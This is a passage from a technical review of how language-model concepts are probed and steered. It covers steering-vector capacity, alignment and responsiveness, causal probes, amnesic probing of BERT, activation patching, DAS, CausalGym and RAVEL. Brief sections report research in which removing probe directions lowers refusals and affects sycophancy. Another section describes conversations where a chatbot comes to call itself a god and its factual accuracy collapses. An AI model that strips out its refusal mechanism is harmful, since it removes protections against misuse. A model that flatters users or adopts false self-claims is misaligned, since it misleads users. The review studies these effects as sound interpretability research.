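How much of an obstacle low responsiveness is also depends on the yardstick. Raising a word's logit by 1 takes it from 50 to 73 per cent, or from 0.1 to 0.27 per cent. The first change is far larger in probability, but both multiply the odds by the same factor. In general, dividing ΔP by P(1 − P) gives the change in log-odds:

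Δ log-odds ≈ capacity · alignment / responsiveness

Responsiveness is now in the denominator. Someone who wants the model to write the word will care about probability. Someone asking whether a direction bears on the concept might prefer log-odds, which Sadeghi and Becker used for sentiment. In that case, a low P doesn't indicate that the direction is wrong.

### The best direction changes with the sentence

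For any one context, the direction that promotes a concept with the best alignment has a formula:

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹ JᵀF r

Here λ is a small constant, no longer an eigenvalue. The part JᵀF r is the gradient of P. The inverse gives less weight to directions that greatly change the output in unrelated ways. At the last layer, it makes the same conversion as dual steering. Shafran and Geva computed v* for every concept in eight neutral texts, at up to 16 tokens in each.

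In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts were nearly at right angles. They became more alike in later layers, but the cosine between them stayed below 0.2 for most of the models. A direction computed in one context and used in another had less than 10% of the best possible alignment in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

This is the most direct evidence against a single fixed direction, but it probably overstates the case. The constant λ was only 0.0001, so the inverse magnifies components that barely affect the output in the context where Shafran and Geva computed them. Those components are close to arbitrary, so they lower the cosine between directions from different contexts, and they may make a direction work less well when it is used in another context.

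The lists of tokens are rough as well. A token counts as representing a concept if it occurs in the training completions for that concept and never in the neutral ones. With 243 single-sentence completions on each side, many ordinary words will qualify by chance. A concept like trust also calls for different words in different sentences, so some of the variation comes from which word fits rather than from how the model represents trust. By contrast, HDMI's edit from "is" to "are" involves just two tokens, and at the final layer it is the same vector in every sentence.

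A fixed vector can work moderately well in most contexts even when the directions for different contexts have a low cosine with one another, though it may not be the best vector in any of them. The mean difference behaves roughly this way. If many directions of length 1 have a cosine of c with one another, their average has a cosine of about √c with each of them, or about 0.45 for c = 0.2.

Khorasani and colleagues' complaint about probes therefore also applies to the mean difference, which is an average over contexts too. Its advantage in steering doesn't make it the direction the model uses in a particular sentence. HDMI does better in earlier layers, where its gradient varies with the sentence, but like v* it requires knowing which tokens to promote.

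### When one factor is low

Shafran and Geva then tested steering on 16,000 passages of web text. They added each concept's mean difference at one of the last eight tokens, measured the change in P at the last token, and sorted the cases by whether each factor fell in its top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, low capacity alone cut the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness alone by 95 per cent. With low alignment, steering could make the concept less likely. When all three factors were low, the effect was practically zero.

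Much of this result follows by definition, because the product of the factors equals the effect of a small push. The experiment does confirm that the approximation holds in actual steering and that unfavourable cases are common. Exactly one factor was low in 26 to 31 per cent of the cases sorted.

Negative alignment could also explain some puzzling earlier results recounted in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025). In that earlier work, many behaviours resisted steering at every layer and strength, and some were "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector produced the opposite of the intended effect.

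In a more useful test, Shafran and Geva kept the vector fixed and changed only which tokens they added it to. At each step of generation, they calculated the product of the three factors for every earlier token and steered at the quarter that ranked best. The steering score was on average 44 per cent higher than with the same number of randomly chosen tokens, and higher in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer. Steering at the worst quarter lowered the score by about 15 per cent. So a direction sometimes appears to fail because it was added at the wrong tokens. But the method needs new gradients at every step, as well as the list of tokens.

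### Causal probes

Shafran and Geva also used capacity to correct the probe. For each concept and layer, they averaged G over the training texts, counting effects on the current prediction and the next seven. They kept the 128 directions with the highest capacity, which is 3 to 4 per cent of the dimensions. They then trained a linear probe as usual, but projected its weights onto the span of those 128 directions after every training step. They call the result a causal probe.

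They scored it by steering 50-token continuations of 16 neutral openings and having a language model grade how clearly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The median improvement over an ordinary probe was 118 per cent for Gemma, 57 for Qwen, 23 for Mistral and 17 for Llama. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent.

There is a mismatch between detecting and steering, but training a probe doesn't have to produce it. An ordinary probe puts part of its weight on components that help it classify but do little for steering, and it keeps most of its accuracy without them.

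Causal probes often steered only about as well as the mean difference, which needs the same labels but no gradients or training. They are mainly of interest to someone who wants one direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model.

It is also unclear whether capacity made the difference. Shafran and Geva chose the best steering strength for each method, so a low-capacity probe could have compensated with greater steering strength, up to a point. Confining a probe to any 128 directions restricts it strongly, and Emneby and colleagues got much better steering from a simple penalty on large weights. A probe confined to the 128 directions in which hidden states vary most would have been a good control, but the comparison included only ordinary probes, the mean difference and ReFT-r1.

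### Directions that change their meaning in conversation

A fixed direction can also fail if hidden states start to fall on the other side of it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes on Gemma-3-27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. The probes took as input the hidden state at the "Yes" or "No" that followed the question.

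In a warm-up test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The probe's readings also reversed, scoring false answers to basic science questions as more factual than true ones. Such a probe may have learned only which answer the model is supposed to give. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that training had to find a direction that still tracked the facts when the instructions changed.

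They then replayed conversations, including one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and another in which it makes spiritual claims about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe kept working for general science questions, but its readings reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched depending on which side was speaking. Science fiction stories about similar topics had much less effect.

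The model's own answers changed correspondingly. In the chakra conversation, its accuracy on related questions fell from 78 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. Lampinen and colleagues favour the interpretation that the direction represents what counts as true for the role the model is playing. In ordinary use this coincides with what is true, so ordinary training examples would not reveal the difference.

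Steering along such a direction had opposite effects at different points in some conversations, though not in all. This is suggestive but limited evidence about what the model uses, because Lampinen and colleagues tried few conversations and steered before the model answered, while the probes read the state afterwards. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test the directions that reversed. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so experiments on small models may miss them. Lampinen and colleagues also didn't test a mean difference, but it would have come from the same question-and-answer pairs, and nothing in its formula would prevent it from reversing too.

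### Choosing a direction for each input

Several steering methods from 2026 do not use a single vector for each concept. *IDEEA* (2026) groups the activations of selected attention heads into clusters and pairs each cluster of positive examples with a cluster of negative examples, which yields several directions for a concept. At run time, it picks either the direction for the cluster nearest the current activation or the direction best aligned with that activation.

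*MetaSteer* (2026) trains an adapter whose effect on the hidden state can vary with the instruction. To check whether the adapter still uses one fixed direction for each concept, the paper compares the concept's average displacement with the mean difference. But a low cosine similarity between the two would not rule out a different fixed direction, and averaging hides any variation between instructions.

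*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives every sample its own axis and assumes that a vector at an angle θ to the axis has an effect proportional to

(cos θ)ᵐ (sin θ)ⁿ

with m and n fixed for each concept. The effect is zero for a push exactly along the axis, and greatest where tan²θ = n/m, or 45 degrees if m and n are equal. This would explain why a vector can work for one sample and fail for another. But the multiplication is itself an assumption, and it is a strange one, because it rules out steering straight towards the concept.

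### Many vectors with the same effect

Even within a single context, different vectors can have the same effect. For example, if a model's output depends only on the first of two numbers, adding (1, 1) has the same effect as adding (1, −1), although the two vectors are perpendicular. Galeone and colleagues saw something similar when two perpendicular directions raised refusals by about the same amount.

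Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn the point into a general argument. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ change the logits in the same way, to first order. There are infinitely many such vectors, and no test of the model's outputs can single out one of them as the direction that represents honesty, say. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable.

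The argument is correct for one context, if J has such a v₀. Venkatesh and Kurapath intend it to cover all prompts, which requires the same v₀ to have no effect in any of them. Shafran and Geva found that the influential directions change with the context, so a vector with no effect in one context may well have an effect in another. Testing in more contexts should therefore narrow the choice of vectors, though perhaps never to a single one.

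The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for five traits, such as formality and politeness, with and without a random vector at right angles to the mean difference. Classifiers' scores for the two sets of texts differed on average by 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. But a random vector will seldom make a text more formal, even if it changes the text in other ways.

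Venkatesh and Kurapath's own logit measurements show that adding a perpendicular vector does change the output. In Qwen, a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved the logits 85 to 105 per cent as much as steering did, and in Llama 54 to 84 per cent. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this shift was smaller than the distance between the logits produced by steering with v and those produced by steering with a random vector. Geometry alone predicts that the shift would be 0.71 times that distance, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as either is long. The ratios for Qwen were close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73. Only Llama's ratios, at 0.47 to 0.68, suggest anything beyond the geometric effect.

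They also compared the mean difference with the first principal component, the direction in which the hidden states vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the texts steered with them differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Such a small difference would be remarkable if both vectors worked, but it would be expected if neither had much effect. The comparison doesn't distinguish these cases because it leaves out the unsteered model.

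A successful steering edit still shows only that a vector has a component the model responds to, not that the whole vector is the model's own representation. This holds for a probe direction, a mean difference and HDMI's gradient. Choosing the shortest of the equivalent vectors would remove any part with no effect, but which vector is shortest depends on how one measures length, so Yao and colleagues' objection applies again.

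### Predicting where steering will work

If no vector is guaranteed to work everywhere, it would help to predict where one will work. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) uses the logit lens for this. The method applies the unembedding matrix at each layer and counts how often the correct next word ranks first. This requires prompts with known answers, but no training.

Billa tested whether the logit lens's accuracy on a concept predicts how well steering works for it. He used 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" or "Asia" for continents, and steered with the mean difference at every layer. In five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the lens's best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 across concepts with the largest gain in the target word's probability. Accuracy on the small Qwen model predicted steering in Llama-3.1-8B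 almost as well (0.85), so a researcher could screen concepts on a small model, using less compute.

Some of this correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation stayed at 0.84 or more in three models but dropped to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B.

The method can also be used to choose which layer to steer. Billa steered Gemma-2-2B towards "Paris" on prompts about London. Steering at layer 13 of 26 didn't change the text, but steering at layer 22, where the logit lens is most accurate on these prompts, made the model write that Big Ben is in "the heart of Paris, France".

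Billa contrasts this with trained probes, which had over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. On lists such as months of the year, choosing the layer by the probe's accuracy gave a gain of 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. But on arithmetic, it gave 0.113, compared with 0.130 at the best layer. The 93 per cent figure may also mean very little, because only 10 of the 433 list prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probe's task was to separate those from the others, as Billa's description suggests, always guessing "not November" would be right 98 per cent of the time.

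One of Billa's two exceptions is odd and even numbers. The logit lens had an accuracy of 0.27 for them in Gemma-2-2B, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. When Billa multiplied the steering vector by the unembedding matrix, the word "odd" ranked below 13,000 other tokens, which is poor alignment in Shafran and Geva's terms. The other exception is gender, although its gain of 0.151 is the third largest in Billa's full list of concepts. The probability of "she" was already about 0.4, which supposedly left it little room to gain, but by the three-factor formula, 0.4 is close to the probability at which a word has the most room.

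Each of these concepts is expressed by a single next word, and the logit lens finds such words only in roughly the last quarter of the layers, where few layers remain to process an intervention. The method is much less useful for behaviour that no single word expresses. Sadeghi and Becker steered sentiment and truthfulness a little before the middle of their models, and in Billa's own test on refusals, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, steering worked from the middle layer onwards.

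## What would show that a model uses a property

Steering that makes a model write about Paris instead of London may reveal little about how the model produces its output when nobody intervenes. How much an intervention reveals depends partly on how the researcher chose it.

### When a changed verb is no evidence

Suppose HDMI edits the final hidden state at the gap in "The key ... on the table", and the model now writes "are". The objection that this reveals nothing about grammatical number has three steps:

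1. At the final layer, moving the hidden state along u(are) − u(is) raises the margin by a known amount, whatever else the hidden state contains.
2. A long enough push therefore makes "are" beat "is" in a model that represents number, and also in a model that does not.
3. A result that would occur in both models cannot help anyone tell them apart.

The algebra is correct, but the same method would also make "dog" score higher than "give" at the gap, although neither word has anything to do with whether "key" is singular. The guarantee is weaker in earlier layers. A small step along the gradient still raises the margin unless the gradient is zero, but a large one can affect later layers in unexpected ways.

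An edit computed from a probe for grammatical number gives better evidence that the model uses the property. The probe's training labels describe only the subjects, so the method is not built to change the verb.

Khorasani and colleagues don't rest their case on the verb, since they judge HDMI only by validation probes.

### Whether validation probes answer the objection

After HDMI's edits, a validation probe classifies the subject as plural. The method guarantees the change in verb but not this change in classification, which is therefore a real finding.

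If the validation probe is linear, its direction and u(are) − u(is) cannot be perpendicular at that layer, but a long push needs little alignment. If the push is L times as long as the distance to the probe's boundary, it crosses the boundary whenever

cos θ > 1/L

where θ is the angle between the directions. With L = 2 they must be within 60 degrees of each other, but with L = 10 anything up to 84 degrees will do. Even 84 degrees would be more than chance in Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

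However, such an alignment could arise simply because the validation probe detects the upcoming verb. In grammatical sentences, the subject is plural exactly when the verb is. By the last layer, a good model is about to write the right verb, so a classifier can predict the subject's number from information about the upcoming verb alone. If the validation probe does this, its new reading adds no evidence beyond the new verb. A more demanding test would edit the hidden state at the subject, several layers earlier, or check whether an edit computed from "is" and "are" also makes the model write "themselves" later in the sentence.

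It is also somewhat circular to use probes to validate a method whose main advantage is that it avoids them. If a probe's boundary may not match what the model uses, then crossing a validation probe's boundary may not affect the model either. Khorasani and colleagues could answer that a probe can be good at detecting a property and still give a poor direction for steering, as AxBench found. Validation probes could then reliably show what a hidden state contains, but a model need not use everything its hidden states contain. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy, in which they trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The task gave the models no reason to track the property, yet probes could still learn to predict it.

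### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to change a behaviour. To test whether the direction is necessary for the behaviour, a researcher removes the hidden state's component along it and checks whether the behaviour stops.

A direction can pass the steering test but fail the projection test. In the invented two-number model, steering along the probe direction with c = 3 made the model write "are". But projecting that direction out only reduced the lead of "is" from 2 to 1.2, so the model still wrote "is". The model's output depends only on the second number, and the probe direction only partly overlaps with it.

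A 2026 check of safety probes tested refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Steering changed the behaviour in every case, but removing a direction reduced it in only some. In Gemma-2, removing a logistic regression probe's direction reduced refusals, but removing the mean difference raised them by 3 percentage points. In Llama-3, removing the mean difference reduced sycophancy, while removing the probe's direction had no effect. A confound in the mean difference, such as formality, could explain the Gemma result, because removing the mean difference may take out mostly the confound.

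Removal tests can produce false positives and false negatives. If the edit also destroys a correlated property, the behaviour may stop even though the model never used the target property, as Kumar and colleagues showed with INLP. If the model holds the information in more than one place, the behaviour may continue even though the model normally uses the direction. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 percentage points below usual.

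### What BERT loses when a property is gone

Elazar and colleagues' removal experiments, which they call amnesic probing, test whether BERT needs each of six properties to predict words. The table gives percentages for BERT's last layer, where word prediction is 94 per cent accurate before any property is removed.

| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without as many random directions |
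|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 11 | 76 | 7 | 12 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 13 | 90 | 12 | 56 |
| Coarse part of speech | 32 | 92 | 62 | 90 |
| Type of named entity | 86 | 94 | 83 | 93 |
| Start of a phrase | 59 | 85 | 94 | 94 |
| End of a phrase | 59 | 83 | 94 | 94 |

The probe was most accurate for named entities, but removing that information did much less damage than removing part-of-speech information. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage had a magnitude of only about 0.09.

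That figure depends on comparing raw accuracies. For named entities, 94 per cent accuracy is unimpressive because guessing achieves 86 per cent. The probe's gain over guessing has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the damage from removal. The correlation falls to 0.52 after subtracting the damage done by random directions. Six properties are too few to settle which figure is closest to the truth, but the table doesn't show that probe accuracy is useless as a guide.

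BERT does seem to use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suspected. When they removed information about phrase boundaries from layers 5 to 7, the model became somewhat less accurate at predicting a hidden word. Removing coarse part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. So the layer where a probe detects a property best can be the wrong place to look for evidence that the model uses it.

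They also checked whether the deletion had removed other information, by giving BERT the deleted labels back as an extra input and retraining its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech, but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, where INLP had deleted 738 of 768 dimensions and evidently removed much other information too.

### Finding the encoding of number that BERT uses

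Lasri and colleagues sharpened the test by using a behaviour that depends on the property. Choosing reliably between "goes" and "go" requires knowing the subject's number. If BERT can no longer do this after an encoding of number is erased, they count that encoding as functional.

They trained probes for grammatical number on nouns, on verbs, on the gaps where BERT has to fill in a verb, and on a mixture of these. All of the probes detected number almost perfectly in at least some layers. They then used INLP to erase what each kind of probe had found, either at the subject or at the gap.

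Erasing the noun probes' directions at the subject damaged BERT's choice of verb, and so did erasing the gap probes' directions at the gap. Erasing the verb probes' directions at the subject, or the noun probes' directions at the gap, had almost no effect. BERT therefore uses separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs. The swapped edits also serve as a control, since they suggest that INLP was not simply corrupting the hidden states.

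The probe trained on the mixture could detect number in both nouns and verbs, but erasing its directions affected BERT only at the subject. Someone who had tested the erasure only at the gap would have wrongly concluded that BERT does not use number.

The results also depend on the layer. Erasing number at the subject lowered accuracy only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the gap lowered accuracy only after layer 9. Probes could already read number at the gap in the middle layers, but BERT presumably did not need that copy yet because it could still get the number from the rest of the sentence. Much of the information reaches the gap indirectly, through other words. Stopping the gap from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while stopping every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40.

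This is strong evidence that the model uses some of what the probes found. It does not identify a single direction, because INLP deletes several at once, and INLP's problem with correlated properties also applies here.

### Swapping in hidden states from real sentences

Steering and removal can push a hidden state to values that no sentence would produce. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that most conceivable interventions can do this. Interchange interventions, also called activation patching, instead use a value the model computed on another input.

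To test where a model stores the subject's grammatical number, a researcher runs the model on "The key on the table" and "The keys on the table", then replaces the hidden state at "key" in some layer with the one at "keys". If the model then gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the copied state contains something that affects the verb. But it also contains other information about the word, so the swap doesn't isolate number.

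A narrower version swaps only the component along one direction a, of length 1:

h′ = h + (a·h_source − a·h) a

Here h is the original hidden state and h_source is the one from the other sentence. The direction can come from a probe or a mean difference. The other sentence determines how far the state moves, so the researcher doesn't choose a strength. This rules out the very long pushes that make success with HDMI hard to interpret.

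### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the swap itself to find the directions. DAS freezes the model, starts from random directions and adjusts them by gradient descent until swapping in another input's components along them produces the output that input calls for.

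They illustrate why the direction matters with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both inputs are 1. Its two hidden values, h₁ and h₂, are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) give (0.60, 1.28). Suppose we want to edit the hidden state as if the first input had changed from 0 to 1.

| Swap from (1, 1) into (0, 1) | Hidden state | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Output |
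|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | False |
| First hidden number | (0.60, 0.94) | −0.26 | False |
| Component along (0.94, 0.34) | (0.60, 1.28) | +0.08 | True |

The network has a separate representation of its first input, but it lies along a direction that involves both hidden numbers. Swapping only the first hidden number therefore fails, and this failure doesn't show that the representation is missing.

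A researcher using DAS starts with a hypothesis about the steps of the computation. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the hypothesis predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score means all possible interventions have the same effect in the network as in the hypothesised algorithm.

Even a perfect score does not prove that the model stores the property itself. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a part of the hidden state that behaved exactly like a record of whether one word implies the other. Closer inspection showed that this part held separate representations of the two words, which the model needed to work out the relation. The swap had moved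 both representations together, so it had the same effect as swapping a record of the relation.

### DAS against probes in CausalGym

Khorasani and colleagues took their test sentences from CausalGym but replaced its scoring with validation probes. In the original benchmark, Arora and colleagues swapped one component at a time between the paired sentences and measured the effect on the next word:

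score = log [p′(y_source) / p′(y_base)] − log [p(y_source) / p(y_base)]

Here y_base and y_source are the correct next words for the original sentence and the other sentence, and p and p′ are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. The score is the increase in the margin between the two words' logits. HDMI maximises this same quantity, so with enough steps it could score arbitrarily high.

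Arora and colleagues trained each method on 400 examples per task and tested it on 100 others, at every layer and at several positions in the sentence. They took the result from the best position in each layer and averaged these results over layers and all 29 tasks.

DAS might succeed merely because it sees the output during training. To test this, a control experiment replaced the right words with irrelevant ones, so that a swap from "John" to "Jane" had to turn "dog" into "give" instead of "he" into "she". No mechanism in the model connects a person's gender to those words. Each method's adjusted score is its original score minus its effect on this control.

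| Pythia model | DAS | Probe | Mean difference | DAS, adjusted | Probe, adjusted | Mean difference, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

Before the adjustment, DAS has about three times the effect of the probe. Afterwards DAS loses this lead, and the probe has the larger effect in all six models with 160 million parameters or more. DAS even finds an effect in a newly initialised model, which has learned nothing.

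A linear approximation shows how this can happen. Let Δ be the average difference between the paired hidden states, and g the gradient of the margin. Swapping along a changes the margin by

(a·Δ)(a·g)

Swapping a component of the activations between two sentences changes the output only if the component differs between them and the output responds to it. Let Δ be the mean difference between the sentences' activations, g the gradient of the output margin, and c the cosine between them. Swapping along Δ changes the margin by ‖Δ‖‖g‖c. The best direction is halfway between Δ and g, and swapping along it changes the margin by ‖Δ‖‖g‖(1 + c)/2. When c is zero, the difference between the sentences has no effect on the margin, but DAS can still find a direction that changes it by half as much as if c were one.

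For example, suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, while the output depends only on the second, which is always 0. DAS would find the direction (0.71, 0.71). Replacing the singular state's component along that direction with the plural state's turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which changes the output. No sentence produces the state (0, 1), even though both original states came from real sentences. Swapping the whole hidden state would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged, showing that the model ignores grammatical number. A partial swap that works where a full swap fails is therefore suspect.

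On these grammatical tasks, the probe beat the mean difference at every model size, the opposite of what happened in AxBench. (Arora and colleagues used the better of two probes in models above 70 million parameters, but the probe also won in the three smallest models.) The same formula helps explain this result. No direction has a larger a·Δ than the mean difference, so in this approximation the probe can only have won by having a larger a·g, which means it pointed closer than the mean difference did to the direction that the later layers respond to.

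The Fisher discriminant, by contrast, barely beat a random direction, with scores between 0.08 and 0.37. Most of these models have more hidden-state dimensions than training examples for the discriminant, so the inverse covariance probably magnified noise.

### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

CausalGym doesn't test whether a swap disturbs other properties. Huang and colleagues built RAVEL to test this, using facts that a model has learned about cities, Nobel laureates and other entities. They take a component of the hidden state at the last token of "Tokyo" and insert it into the model as it processes text about Paris. If the component encodes only the continent, the model should now output Asia as the continent of Paris but still output French as the language spoken there.

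"Cause" is the share of swaps that change the intended fact, and "Iso" is the share that leave another fact unchanged. The final score is their arithmetic mean. The table gives results for Llama2-7B, in per cent. The adversarial probe works like RLACE, one of the removal methods that Canby and colleagues tested on BERT.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
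| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained for both scores | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Leaving the model alone would score about 50, because every other fact stays unchanged, so the adversarial probe does no better than no intervention. DAS does better, but it has an advantage because its training objective is the Cause score itself.

Plain DAS often changes too much. Swapping the component that DAS linked to the continent also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. A Paris in Asia should arguably have a different time zone, so whether this counts as damage depends on what the researcher means by changing only the continent. Training DAS to also preserve the other facts largely removed such effects. Country and language stayed entangled under all five supervised methods, as did latitude and longitude, which makes it more likely that the model itself ties these facts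 together.

### What DAS needs for each property

DAS doesn't avoid the labelling work that Khorasani and colleagues criticize in probes, because each property needs its own training set. Each example must include two matched inputs and the output the model should give after the swap. Preserving other properties requires more examples for each one.

Training DAS also requires running the model and computing gradients through it throughout, so saved hidden states are not enough. In CausalGym, each task needed a new direction for every combination of layer and position. With the original method, researchers also have to find by trial and error how many dimensions a property occupies, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns this number.
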